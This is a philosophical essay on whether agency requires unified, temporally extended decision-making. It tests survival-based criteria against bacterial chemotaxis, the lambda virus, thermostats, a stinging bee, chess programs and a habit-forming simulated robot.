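# Must an agent have unified, temporally extended decision-making?

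## What does it mean to ask whether something is an agent?

In philosophy, an agent is a being or system that acts, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers, biologists, cognitive scientists and designers of artificial systems all use the word "agent", but they disagree about how much a thing must be able to do to count as one. Some count a bacterium swimming towards food. Others reserve the word for a creature that decides from a single point of view, or whose decisions are coherent from one day to the next. They disagree about whether agency requires decision-making that is unified and extended over time, or something much less demanding.

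### Doing something and having something happen

In a very loose sense, agency is nearly everywhere, since any two things in causal contact "act on" each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, and they start from a contrast. Harry Frankfurt (1978, quoted in Butterfill's *Lecture 14*) described the problem of action as explaining the contrast "between what an agent does and what merely happens to him". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man who bumps into the person behind him. The bump is something he did if he jumped back to avoid a car, even though he never meant to hit anyone, but not if a dizzy spell toppled him.

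It can be hard to tell from the physics whether someone is acting. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares a person diving off a cliff into the sea with a person falling off it. Apart from a split second at the edge, gravity and air resistance dominate both descents in the same way. A movement also isn't an action just because it starts inside the body. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from her own muscles and uses her own energy, but we don't count it among her actions.

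The best-known account of the contrast goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson and has two parts. The first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, makes intentional action basic and links acting intentionally closely to acting for a reason. If you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description, turning on the light. According to the second part, the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way, and the same states explain it by showing what the agent saw in doing it. For example, someone's thirst and her belief that there is a drink in the fridge cause her to go to the kitchen and also make sense of her going. Anscombe accepted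 the first part but rejected the second, because she thought the connection between reasons and actions was logical and so could not be causal.

The theory needs the words "in the right way" because the right mental state can cause the right movement without the person acting. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. Defenders of the theory have worked on such deviant causal chains for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as the theory's most serious and persistent problem.

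Simpler creatures raise a different problem. Beliefs, desires and intentions are normally understood as mental representations that an agent can combine in reasoning. Davidson thought that having them required language, so only humans qualified. Frankfurt replied with the example of spiders, and the lecture notes *Mind and Reality* lay out his argument in steps. There is a contrast between what a spider does and what merely happens to it, and the same contrast exists in humans. Spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore it cannot explain it in us.

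A defender of the standard theory will resist the second step. Perhaps there are several contrasts between activity and passivity, and intention marks the human one. The theory then describes one central kind of agency, intentional agency, and is compatible with more basic kinds. This seems a fair way to save the theory, but it concedes that the theory cannot explain what makes something an agent at all. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes the related complaint that starting from human intentional action leaves philosophers with little positive to say about more elementary forms.

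Biologists have their own reasons for wanting a broader account of agency. Desmond and Huneman describe an increasingly influential approach in which an organism's behaviour makes sense only in light of the whole organism's goals, rather than its individual genes or traits. A report from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) asks why we should rule out purposes in simpler organisms if we recognise them in our own behaviour. It also acknowledges the danger of anthropomorphism. People readily explain the movements of animated objects on a screen by desires and beliefs, so the fact that something looks purposeful is weak evidence that it is an agent.

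Barandiaran and colleagues propose three explicit criteria for agency. A system must distinguish itself from its environment, be an active source of its interaction with that environment, and regulate that activity by some goal or norm of its own. A cell undergoing passive osmosis and a kitten warming up against its mother both fail the second criterion because neither drives the exchange, even if it benefits from it. A Parkinson's tremor fails the third because the person isn't regulating the movement by any goal or norm. A bacterium that uses energy from its metabolism to swim up a food gradient meets all three.

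*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead argues that the essential property of agents, natural or artificial, is the ability to model what would follow from their different possible actions. This criterion is functional because it depends on what a system's parts and states do, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it is conscious. It may be a harder test for a bacterium to pass.

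### Which question is being asked?

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. O'Brien, in *Intentional agency*, observes that the intentional agents we consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and that we tend to notice the features that make them so. A typical adult does things, mostly for sensible reasons, and can be held to account for them. Because these traits occur together, it is easy to mistake what one of them requires for what another requires.

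One can ask what makes something an agent at all, which is a question about minimal agency. One can also ask what makes it a good or rational agent, such as one that chooses suitable means to its ends or doesn't undo its own earlier work. A third question is what makes it autonomous or responsible, so that its conduct expresses motives it stands behind and others may reasonably praise or blame it. The same person can meet one of these standards and fail another. Someone who spends the rent on lottery tickets is acting, but foolishly. If she does it from a compulsion she hates, she may not be acting autonomously, but she is still acting when she buys the tickets.

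The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute that shows how these questions get mixed up. Frankfurt had noticed that a person can fail to identify with one of her own motives. David Velleman concluded that the standard theory leaves the agent out, because she may disown the beliefs and desires that cause her action, and then they don't amount to *her* taking part. Alfred Mele answered that she does take part in such a case, but defectively. If we separate defective participation from no participation, the fact that the theory doesn't explain wholehearted or self-controlled action is no longer a reason to think it doesn't explain action at all. Mele seems right about this much, so a good account of acting at one's best may be a poor account of what it takes to act.

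"Agents must be unified" can answer any of the three questions. As a claim about minimal agency, it means that if nothing brings a system's tendencies together, things happen in the system but it is not an agent.

The requirement of unified, temporally extended decision-making is weaker as a claim about rationality than as a claim about agency, since it then means that a divided agent acts badly, not that she fails to act. In *Agency and time*, an introduction to the subject, Ferrero (2022) summarises work by Chrisoula Andreou on the rationality claim. Andreou considers modelling a person as a series of momentary agents who may not identify with one another, and asks why it should then be a mistake for a later one to reverse an earlier one's ranking of the options. In asking this, she assumes that the momentary agents act.

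As a claim about autonomy or responsibility, the slogan is about whether an action is the agent's own in a richer sense. In his account of "full-blown" agency, for example, Michael Bratman holds that certain long-standing policies have the authority to determine where an agent stands because they help to support her identity over time.

Only the claim about minimal agency matters here, and arguments for the other two claims do not support it. Even if it is irrational to break one's resolutions, it doesn't follow that a person who breaks them is not an agent. If anything, her irrationality suggests that she is one, since we don't call involuntary movements such as tremors irrational.

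Some philosophers, however, think that the questions, though different, have a common answer. Constitutivism is the view that certain norms bind agents because meeting them, to some degree, is part of being an agent. In *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, Garnett (2011) says that Christine Korsgaard tries to connect the authority of the moral law to the idea of action, and he has doubts about two steps in her reasoning. If she succeeds, then a theory of acting well is already part of a theory of acting. Keeping the questions apart means that she needs an argument to get from one to the other, but it doesn't refute her.

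### Unity at a time, unity over time and temporal extension

"Unified" and "temporally extended" each cover more than one thing, so some definitions are needed.

Unity at a time is the integration of a system's competing tendencies into one decision at a given moment. Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, illustrates its absence by supposing that the two halves of your brain disagree and each sends its own orders to your limbs, so neither gets anything done. A person in this state lacks unity at a time but still meets Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent be a distinguishable individual.

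Decision-making has unity over time when later decisions continue earlier ones, stay consistent with them or take them into account. Building a house shows this unity, because the builder takes each step with the whole house in mind.

In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero (2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can be temporally extended. It may last longer than a moment, or it may care about distant outcomes. Many agents do both. Any action takes some time, since even a diver needs time to push off, so a requirement of temporal extension is interesting only if it requires more than that.

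These come apart in ordinary life:

- A man signs up for Spanish lessons on Monday with his whole heart. On Tuesday, just as wholeheartedly, he cancels them and buys a guitar, and on Wednesday he sells the guitar, never giving a thought to the day before. He has unity at a time on each day and very little unity over time.
- A woman on her way to an appointment she made a month ago reaches a kerb as a car approaches, and half steps out while half drawing back. Her decisions fit together over the month. For that one second, nothing has settled which way her legs are to go.
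- A leisurely walk can last an hour with each step following the last and no thought for the shape of the whole. The walk is extended, but no plan unifies it.

One form of temporal extension can also occur without the other. Someone who signs a will on the last day of her life cares about events years away that she won't be alive to direct.

### Five test cases and four answers

Five cases will put the proposed criteria under pressure:

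- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. It arguably fits Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything we can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, although a review of Tyler Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity* reports his view that crediting such a device with representations explains nothing.
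- A swimming bacterium moves towards higher concentrations of food, and in doing so helps to keep itself alive. It has no beliefs or intentions in the sense that the standard theory needs.
- A pigeon pecks at one seed after another, concerned only with the seeds close by. Ferrero, whose example this is, notes that the pecking adds up to an extended activity which feeds the bird well after it stops, though the pigeon has no sense of it as extended.
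- A person resolves every Sunday to give up smoking and every Monday, knowingly and without anyone forcing her, lights a cigarette. Each cigarette looks like something she does, while her decisions across the week pull against each other.
- A committee debates a proposal, votes under its rules and sends out a letter in its own name. Its members have separate bodies and separate aims, so whatever unity it has must come largely from its procedures.

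One possible answer is that agency requires neither unity nor temporal extension beyond a trivial amount. The persistence criterion, for instance, requires only that a system select among mutually exclusive options that bear on its own survival. The bacterium and the pigeon then count as agents whether or not they have plans or standpoints. A critic may reply that selecting one option over the others is already a modest sort of unity.

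Another answer is that an agent's decision-making only needs to be unified at a given time. On this view, the smoker is an agent every Monday, regardless of what she resolved on Sunday, and the pigeon is an agent as long as its urges to peck and to flee lead it to do one or the other. Whether the committee is an agent would depend on whether a vote really combines its members' decisions into one.

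A stricter answer also requires unity over time and temporal extension. Its strongest form requires planning agency, the ability to settle future conduct in advance through intentions that normally remain stable. By this standard, the pigeon is not an agent and the smoker may not be one, while a well-run committee with good minutes might have a stronger claim than she does. Many people will reject the answer because of this result, though its defenders can say that she has enough unity over time, since she can at least finish the cigarette.

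The last option is to deny that a single line separates agents from everything else. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, places organisms on a continuum, from bacteria, which he counts as adaptive agents without cognition, to the most sophisticated cognitive agents. Or there may be distinct kinds of agency, each with its own conditions, so that planning is essential to one kind and irrelevant to another. Either view leaves much less to dispute. But someone who thinks that agency comes in degrees must still decide whether the thermostat has a very small amount of it or none.

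## Is it enough to choose between options that affect survival?

Under the persistence criterion, a system is an agent if it selects among mutually exclusive options that affect its own survival. This is about as weak as a test for agency can be while still excluding most things. Several biologists and philosophers of biology hold similar views, but each adds a further requirement, often some kind of unity or duration.

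### What the criterion requires

The criterion has four clauses, and an agent must meet all of them:

- There is a system with a boundary, so that we can tell it from its surroundings.
- It has at least two options, and taking one rules out taking the others at the same time.
- Which option it takes depends on its own state and on how it registers its surroundings.
- The outcome bears on whether the system persists.

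For short, these are the boundary, options, control and stakes clauses.

The boundary clause excludes mere collections. In an example from Barandiaran and colleagues, a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. They think an agent needs more than an outline an observer can draw. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, we have to ask what makes the observer an individual, and the same question repeats without end unless some systems separate themselves from their surroundings. A cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane. The boundary clause as stated doesn't require this, so even a stone meets it.

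The options clause excludes a stone falling down a well, which has only one way to go. It also excludes a cell's digesting sugar while copying its DNA, because the cell does both rather than choosing between them. A system has two options when it has the machinery for either and would have taken the other if its state or surroundings had been different. Having options can't require that the laws of physics leave the future open, because then we would have to settle whether determinism is true before we could say whether anything is an agent.

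Hugh Desmond's *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* discusses a rock balanced on a precipice. The rock can fall to the left or to the right, but it fails the control clause because the wind determines which way it falls. A clockwork toy that drives forward for a while and then turns round also fails the clause. Its own spring and gears determine when it turns, but it detects nothing around it.

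The stakes clause excludes a coin-sorting machine. Which slot a coin drops into depends on the coin and the machine's mechanism, but nothing happens to the machine if it sorts coins wrongly. But the clause shouldn't require a system's survival to depend on every selection. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for an imbalance that doesn't itself endanger the system, as long as correcting it prevents more direct threats.

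### How a bacterium steers

The standard example of a system that meets all four clauses is the bacterium *Escherichia coli* swimming towards food, which biologists call chemotaxis. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe how it swims. The cell has five to ten flagella, long filaments turned by rotary motors. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments come together and push the cell forward in a "run". When one or more turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new, random direction. In a uniform liquid, a run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

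The steps from food to movement are as follows:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules from outside. *E. coli* has five types, which between them respond to certain amino acids and sugars, to oxygen and to some harmful substances.
2. The receptors affect an enzyme inside the cell that attaches phosphate to a signalling protein called CheY. An attractant such as the amino acid aspartate makes the enzyme less active.
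3. CheY that carries phosphate binds to the base of the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When there is less of it, tumbles are rarer and runs last longer.
4. Meanwhile one enzyme keeps adding small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and another removes them. The tags offset the effect of the attractant, so that after some seconds at a steady concentration the cell tumbles at its usual rate again.

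The tags serve as a short memory. They reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the molecules now on the receptors reflect the present one, and the difference shows whether conditions are getting better or worse. In effect, the cell compares roughly the last second with the three or so before it. A much longer memory would be of little use, because jostling water molecules turn such a small cell well off course within about ten seconds.

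The bacterium's choice is made at its motors, between going on and tumbling, because it has no means of picking a direction. The chemistry only changes the odds, so any one tumble may happen by chance. But the odds change with the bacterium's surroundings and with the cell's own record of the last few seconds, whereas the load on a die never changes. A critic who says that a loaded die doesn't choose how to land could therefore still accept that the bacterium differs from the die. Responding in this way seems enough for the control clause, although the clause then explains a series of runs rather than a single one.

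So even in the simplest standard case of agency, a bacterium's behavior depends on the past few seconds. It doesn't obviously depend on any prediction, since nothing in the pathway represents where the cell will be if it keeps swimming. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the bacterium doesn't even have access to its own movement through space. It encounters only a sequence of stronger and weaker concentrations, and an observer adds the spatial description. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 paper, requires agents to model what would follow from their possible actions, which this pathway doesn't seem to do.

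The survival of *E. coli* doesn't always depend on swimming, since it can live perfectly well in a flask of rich broth without going anywhere. Desmond also cites evidence that how strongly a substance attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow, perhaps because chemotaxis has other uses, such as spreading into new places. The bacterium therefore meets the stakes clause only if "bears on whether it persists" describes a tendency across the conditions in which such cells live. That reading is reasonable, because we say that people eat to stay alive even though their survival doesn't depend on any particular meal.

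### What the biological accounts add

Bechtel and Bich argue that any organism must make decisions to stay alive. Living things decay unless they keep taking in matter and energy and rebuilding themselves. They do this with what Bechtel and Bich call production mechanisms, such as the flagellum or the enzymes that assemble proteins. Because conditions change and a cell doesn't have the energy or room to run all of these mechanisms at once, something has to control which ones operate and when. By a decision, Bechtel and Bich mean a control mechanism measuring conditions, evaluating the alternatives by some norm and selecting one. The norm is built into the mechanism, so the cell needn't represent it.

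Bechtel and Bich make a strong case that organisms need control, but it is less clear that all such control should be called decision-making. Their smallest example is a single enzyme with two binding sites, where a molecule at one site changes how fast the other works. On their view, the enzyme makes a decision. If everything that makes decisions were an agent, a cell would contain an enormous number of agents. Bechtel and Bich avoid this result by saying that the enzyme decides *for* the organism, which builds it and supplies it with energy. The stakes clause supports them here, because it is the cell that the enzyme helps to maintain.

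The unity in their account is therefore that of a body whose parts depend on one another. They don't require the decision-making itself to be unified, and they describe many control mechanisms working fairly independently, with none controlling the whole system. They also don't set a minimum duration, though one of their examples extends over a much longer time than chemotaxis. Some cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have a chemical clock in which a protein gains and loses phosphate in a cycle of about 24 hours. The protein's state represents the time of day and helps control which genes are active. In constant light, descendants of the original cells kept up the rhythm for two weeks, the longest period anyone had measured.

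Barandiaran and colleagues require more than choosing between options that affect survival. They define agency relative to a particular exchange, or "coupling", between a system and its environment. First, the system must be a network of processes that depends on conditions in the environment. Each process must depend on at least one other and enable at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. Second, the system must modulate the coupling adaptively, by changing the constraints on the exchange in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes.

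They also write down what it is for a system to be the active side of an exchange, which they call interactional asymmetry. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions that constrain how the two affect each other:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

In the two differential equations, agent and environment each change under the influence of both. Only the last line is one-sided, because in it the agent changes p, part of the conditions under which they interact, during some interval T. When a bird glides, for example, the wind supplies most of the energy, but slight movements of the wings alter how the wind carries the bird, so gliding is something the bird does.

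Selecting among exclusive options is only one way of modulating a coupling. A cell also modulates its coupling when it pumps ions across its membrane a little faster or slower, and it may never face two options that rule each other out. The persistence criterion is therefore stricter than the 2009 definition in this respect, though it is looser in others. The definition makes the unity of the organism part of what an agent is, and a note adds that the regulation can't come from a central controller inside the organism, because a part that followed a fixed norm of its own would act on the rest as an outside constraint. The definition also requires duration, since a snapshot of the network would be "a picture of a dead organization" and regulation needs some delay between a disturbance and the response to it.

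Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, gives five conditions for agency, which he adapts from his own definition of free will:

- There is a definite entity to which we can attribute agency.
- It has viable alternative actions to select from.
- Nothing stops it from carrying out at least two of them.
- A non-random process inside it generates its "will", his word for the immediate cause of what it does.
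- In similar circumstances it may act differently, if it generates a different will.

Farnsworth's conditions on alternatives match the options clause, and his conditions on the will are a version of the control clause. None of his five conditions is a stakes clause, although he holds that autonomous agency requires both an organisation that produces itself and an internal goal, and that so far only organisms have both. He includes unity by using the word "entity", because he thinks every part of a free agent must be causally connected to every other part. He requires very little duration. An agent's next state must depend partly on its present one, but it need not depend on earlier states.

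Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, set the most criteria. They want to show that a whole organism, and not just its parts or environment, can cause what it does. Their eight criteria are energetic separation from the environment, persistence, activity that starts from within, holistic integration, some indeterminacy in the lowest-level physics, higher-level patterns that many different low-level arrangements could produce, a history that explains why the system works as it does, and norms that belong to the whole agent. They consider each of these necessary but a matter of degree. On persistence, they say only that an agent must last long enough to cause an effect, and that asking for an exact minimum is probably unproductive.

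Potter and Mitchell base their case for integration on bacterial chemotaxis. The path from receptor to flagellum looks like a simple chain of causes mainly because experimenters hold the rest of the cell steady. Normally, the cell's metabolic state changes how it responds to the same stimulus. Bacteria also combine information about acidity, temperature and the concentration of dissolved substances. They conclude that no isolated pathway determines the behaviour. Their evidence does count against the simple chain, but it shows only that many parts affect the outcome, not that those parts produce a single, coherent decision.

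The criterion implies that an agent must last for some time, because a thing that existed only for an instant couldn't have its persistence at stake. But a thing can last without its decisions being connected over time, so the stakes clause doesn't require an agent to plan or even to remember.

### A thermostat and a virus

On a loose reading, a thermostat's casing gives it a boundary. It can turn the heating on or off, but not both. Which it does depends on the temperature it registers and on its own state, including the setting and often whether the heating is already on. It fails only the stakes clause, because the temperature of an ordinary room doesn't affect whether the device survives.

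This is a weak reason for excluding the thermostat, because it depends on where the thermostat is. Suppose we move it to an unheated hut, where a hard frost would crack its circuit board, and set it to turn on a heater at five degrees. Its switching now affects whether it persists, and it meets all four clauses. It is hard to believe that the move has made it an agent.

A defender of the criterion could accept the result and say that the thermostat in the hut is an extremely simple agent. A better reply is to tighten the boundary and stakes clauses along the lines of the 2009 definition. The parts of a thermostat don't maintain one another. If you take it apart, the sensor and the switch will stay unchanged for years, whereas the parts of a separated cell soon break down. The five-degree norm also comes from whoever turned the dial. This reply works, but it means that selecting among options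 that affect survival is no longer enough, because the system must also be a self-maintaining whole.

The lambda virus is a problem for the boundary clause. It infects *E. coli* by injecting its DNA, and the infection then takes one of two courses. The viral genes may turn the cell into a factory for new viruses, which burst out and kill it, typically within about an hour. Or the viral DNA may join the bacterium's chromosome and lie dormant, and the cell copies it each time it divides. Molecular biologists often refer to the virus's "decision" between these two courses.

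The outcome depends largely on a viral protein called CII, which the host's enzymes break down. If enough CII survives, it triggers production of a repressor, a protein that blocks the genes for killing the cell. CII levels tend to be higher when the cell is short of food and when several viruses have infected it at once. Fresh hosts may be hard to find under both conditions, so lying dormant makes sense. If something such as ultraviolet light later damages the cell's DNA, the cell's emergency response destroys the repressor, and the dormant virus starts to multiply.

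There are two exclusive options, and which one occurs depends on a viral mechanism that responds to the host's condition. It is less clear what system does the selecting. The virus's protein shell stays outside the bacterium. Inside there is only a length of DNA and the proteins that the host's machinery makes from it, mixed with everything else in the cell. When several viruses infect the same cell, their proteins mix as well, and it isn't obvious whether to count one selection or several.

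It is also unclear whose persistence is at stake. Both courses produce copies of the viral DNA, so they preserve a lineage. If the persistence of copies counts, the virus meets the stakes clause. But it is still not a self-maintaining whole, since the host does nearly all the building and repairing. The lambda virus is therefore an agent on a loose reading of the clauses, but not on the reading that excludes the thermostat in the hut. Anyone who wants to count the virus as an agent needs another way to exclude the thermostat.

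### Does natural selection do the choosing?

A bacterium may seem too simple to be an agent. It swims towards aspartate because its ancestors that did so left more descendants than those that didn't. Perhaps the bacterium doesn't choose to do this, and only carries out behaviour that natural selection produced. Desmond raises this objection to the common view that agency is the capacity for goal-directed behaviour. He says that a robot lawnmower doesn't cause its own behaviour, because its design does, and that an organism likewise doesn't cause its goal-directed behaviour if natural selection produced it.

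Desmond puts the point in a formula, B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses, B is what it does, and f is the rule that connects them. If natural selection explains f, then selection has "pre-decided" what the organism will do in each kind of situation, and the concept of agency adds nothing to the explanation. Desmond acknowledges that "pre-decided" is a metaphor.

Desmond instead models agency on deliberation. A judge who passes sentence by a fixed table, taking off a set number of months for each mitigating factor, is only calculating, because whoever wrote the table did the deliberating. A judge who deliberates starts with no outcome fixed, weighs the particulars of the case and then settles on a sentence. Desmond thinks something with the same structure can happen in an animal. Suppose a gazelle is feeding as a lion approaches. It has evolved one mechanism for feeding and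 another for fleeing, and when the lion is at a certain distance, the two are in balance. If no inherited rule covers this situation, the gazelle itself determines whether it runs or stays.

Physicists call this kind of process symmetry breaking. When hot iron cools below a certain temperature, its regions become magnetic in particular directions, though nothing outside the iron favoured those directions. In Desmond's account, the weighing can consist of competing mechanisms, so it doesn't require a mind. It matters whether some outside principle of design already fixed how the competition would end, but the account doesn't require a break in the chain of causes.

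Desmond leaves open whether *E. coli* passes. Its receptors can send it conflicting signals, and he cites findings that bacteria pause when this happens, which looks like a balance between goals. The receptors also work together in clusters, and the make-up of a cluster may be unique to the individual cell. To know whether the bacterium is an agent in such a case, we would have to know whether selection has fixed how it resolves the conflict. Desmond rejects the question of whether an organism as a whole is an agent. He thinks we should ask about particular pieces of behaviour, and that the same creature may be an agent in some and an automaton in others.

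The best reply to the objection is that it treats two questions as one. Potter and Mitchell distinguish what triggers a behaviour from what gave the system its structure. Natural selection explains why *E. coli* has a mechanism that prolongs runs when food becomes more plentiful, but not why a particular bacterium kept going at a particular moment instead of tumbling. To explain that, we need the concentration of food outside the cell and the tags on its receptors. Selection works on populations over many generations and doesn't respond to how much aspartate is next to a particular cell today. So it can't have selected the run, even if it is the reason the cell can select one.

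Potter and Mitchell go further and argue that an organism's reasons come from its history of selection. Food is good *for* the bacterium, they argue, because moving towards it helped its ancestors to persist. This is more open to dispute, since a lawnmower's history of design also explains why it responds to long grass. They would have to answer that nothing is good or bad for the lawnmower as a whole, which relies on the stakes clause again.

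Desmond's own argument also has a gap. To show that selection can't fix all behaviour in advance, he cites a mathematical result that some decision problems under incomplete information are undecidable, so no set of commands could settle what to do. But the result concerns a general method for solving every problem in a very large class. It doesn't follow that a simple rule can't govern the behaviour of any particular organism. *E. coli* has very incomplete information about where the food is, and it finds food by following the rule of tumbling less when conditions improve.

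He also allows that natural selection may have produced the capacity to deliberate, which makes it hard to distinguish an inherited mechanism for resolving conflicts from an inherited capacity to resolve them. It seems better to treat the difference as one of degree. Farnsworth does this with a measure that counts how many levels of an organism's control come from the organism itself. He gives *E. coli* a score of one, because its behavior depends on information inside it, but that information is inherited. An animal that has learned a target level from its own experience scores higher. On this view, natural selection limits how far a bacterium's choices are its own, but the bacterium still makes choices.

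Other accounts avoid the competition between organism and selection. Tyler Burge, as Desmond summarises him, takes primitive agency to be goal-directed, functional behaviour by a whole organism. Natural selection may have given the behaviour its function, as long as the whole organism produces it and not just a part, so an animal's running can count but its heart's pumping can't. It is hard to say, though, when the whole organism is behaving. A fever affects the whole body and probably serves a function, but having one isn't something the patient does. Burge could answer that a fever isn't behaviour, but he would then need an account of behaviour that doesn't already assume agency.

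Fulda argues that philosophers struggle to make sense of bacteria because they assume that agency requires cognition. On that assumption, bacteria must be either mere automata or full cognitive agents, and he finds both descriptions implausible. He proposes instead that agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer a particular creature. A rising concentration of sugar, for example, gives a swimming bacterium an opportunity to move toward food.

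Desmond replies to accounts of this type that an inherited programme could produce every such response from environmental cues. Fulda can say that he is describing the behaviour as a whole, and that an account of the underlying machinery doesn't compete with his description. That seems right, but it makes the description easy to satisfy. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger also responds to an opportunity. To exclude it, Fulda would have to say that the charger is no opportunity for the machine because nothing is good for the machine, which is the stakes clause again.

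Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, find goal-directedness almost everywhere. They count a thing as goal-directed if it tends to return to its course after a disturbance and to find that course from various starting points, directed by a larger surrounding "field". Even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it. Agency also requires the directing field to be inside the system. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries away from the shore with one who swims out to escape the noise of children playing. The swimmer's own wants direct the muscles only in the second case. They call a bacterium "at least somewhat agential" because it controls its flagellum.

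One of Babcock and McShea's examples also suggests an answer to the objection from natural selection. On the Aldabra atoll, birds called rails have repeatedly evolved flightlessness. Babcock and McShea regard this trend as goal-directed but deny that the lineage is an agent, because the island's ecology directs it from outside. We can likewise say that natural selection has directed the *E. coli* lineage from outside while signals inside each cell direct its flagella, and these two claims are compatible.

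However, Babcock and McShea's own account of guidance makes the bacterium a harder case than they suggest. A dung beetle navigates by polarised light in the sky. When researchers blocked the beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could no longer keep a course away from the dung pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light guides the beetle and that its nervous system alone could not. By the same reasoning, the food gradient guides the bacterium, and the gradient lies outside the cell. They can reply that agency comes in degrees and depends on whether the guidance is mainly internal, but then we need a way to weigh internal guidance against external guidance. A thermostat, too, contains a circuit that controls a switch inside the same casing. If internal control were enough for agency, it would be hard to deny that a thermostat has a little agency.

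## Can something be an agent without a stake in its own survival?

The thermostat in the hut suggests that a survival test is too easy to pass, but it may also be too hard. Some animals act in ways that kill them, and some machines select their actions very well although the results make no difference to them. If these animals and machines are agents, it isn't because they have a stake in surviving.

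### A bee and a chess program

A worker honeybee that stings a bear raiding the hive soon dies, because her barbed sting lodges in the bear's skin and tears out of her body. Stinging the bear seems to be as much an action of hers as anything an insect does.

Taken literally, the stakes clause covers a bee that dies when she stings, because stinging affects whether she persists. But a system that reliably destroyed itself would meet the clause just as well as one that kept itself alive. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition is stricter. It requires an agent's actions to help maintain some of its own processes, and stinging maintains none of the bee's.

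A defender can reply that the test applies to the whole animal, not to each thing it does. The bee has spent weeks feeding herself, keeping warm and avoiding danger, so she is an agent, and stinging is one of her actions. This reply is fair, but it weakens the link between survival and action. Many things happen in a bee's body that aren't her doing. If the sting is her doing even though it kills her, something other than survival must distinguish her actions from those other events.

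Another reply is that the sting helps the colony persist, but this would make the colony the agent. Bechtel and Bich said that an enzyme decides *for* the cell that builds it, and by the same reasoning the bee would decide for the colony. Appealing to the genes she shares with her sisters has a similar problem, because it counts the survival of copies, as we would have to do to count the lambda virus as an agent.

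The chess program is the opposite case. It has many legal moves but can make only one, and its choice depends on the position and its own calculations. But it gains nothing from continuing to run, and winning or losing doesn't affect whether someone switches it off.

Here defenders usually accept that the program isn't an agent, since its standard for a good move comes from the people who wrote it. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* argues similarly that we shouldn't be content to imitate intelligent behaviour under norms imposed from outside, and should ask why a system generates norms of its own. This position is consistent, but it's not obvious that an agent's norms have to start inside it. When a clerk files papers by a rule that others wrote, the filing is still her own action. The defender has to say that the clerk made the rule her own, perhaps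 because she needs the job, and that the program can't do the same.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who understand agency as goal-directedness, treat self-preservation as only one of its several dimensions, alongside others such as having options, influencing the world and adapting to it. They say that content recommenders and GPS navigation systems are somewhat goal-directed despite having no drive to preserve themselves. They suggest that so many agents try to survive because an agent that doesn't persist can't coherently pursue a goal. On this view, survival is a means to long-term goals, whereas on the biological accounts, goals exist because organisms must work to survive. If MacDermott and colleagues are right, an agent whose goal takes only one step to achieve doesn't need to last beyond that step.

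### From a living body to a habit

Some defenders keep the idea of a stake but no longer require a living body. They are mostly enactivists, who explain minds through an organism's activity in its surroundings, and they argue that a habit can also need to keep itself going.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a computer model of how this could happen. Its controller steers a simulated robot as follows:

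1. At any moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor settings together give a point in a "sensorimotor space".
2. As the robot moves, the controller lays down nodes. Each one records a point the robot passed through, how its state was changing there, and a weight.
3. When the robot comes close to a recorded point again, the nodes nearby push its motors to change as they did before.
4. The weight of every node steadily falls, but rises again whenever the robot passes close by.

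Behaviour that keeps returning the robot to the same states renews the nodes that produce it, while other behaviour fades. Egbert and Barandiaran compare this to a path through grass, which people follow because it is there and keep from growing over by walking on it.

In one experiment, they trained the robot to respond to a light and then kept moving it to random positions. The behaviour continued long after the original nodes would have faded without reinforcement. In another, they skipped the training and started with 5,000 random nodes. The robot still settled into repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one group, it circled the light in a square with rounded corners. Robots with other random nodes formed habits of staying away from the light.

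A habit of this kind disappears if something prevents the robot from carrying it out. According to *Bringing Forth Within*, the habit has its own norms because it lasts only under certain conditions, such as frequent enough repetition, which makes some actions necessary to maintain it. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* adds that people may prefer one of several equally effective ways of doing something simply because they are used to it.

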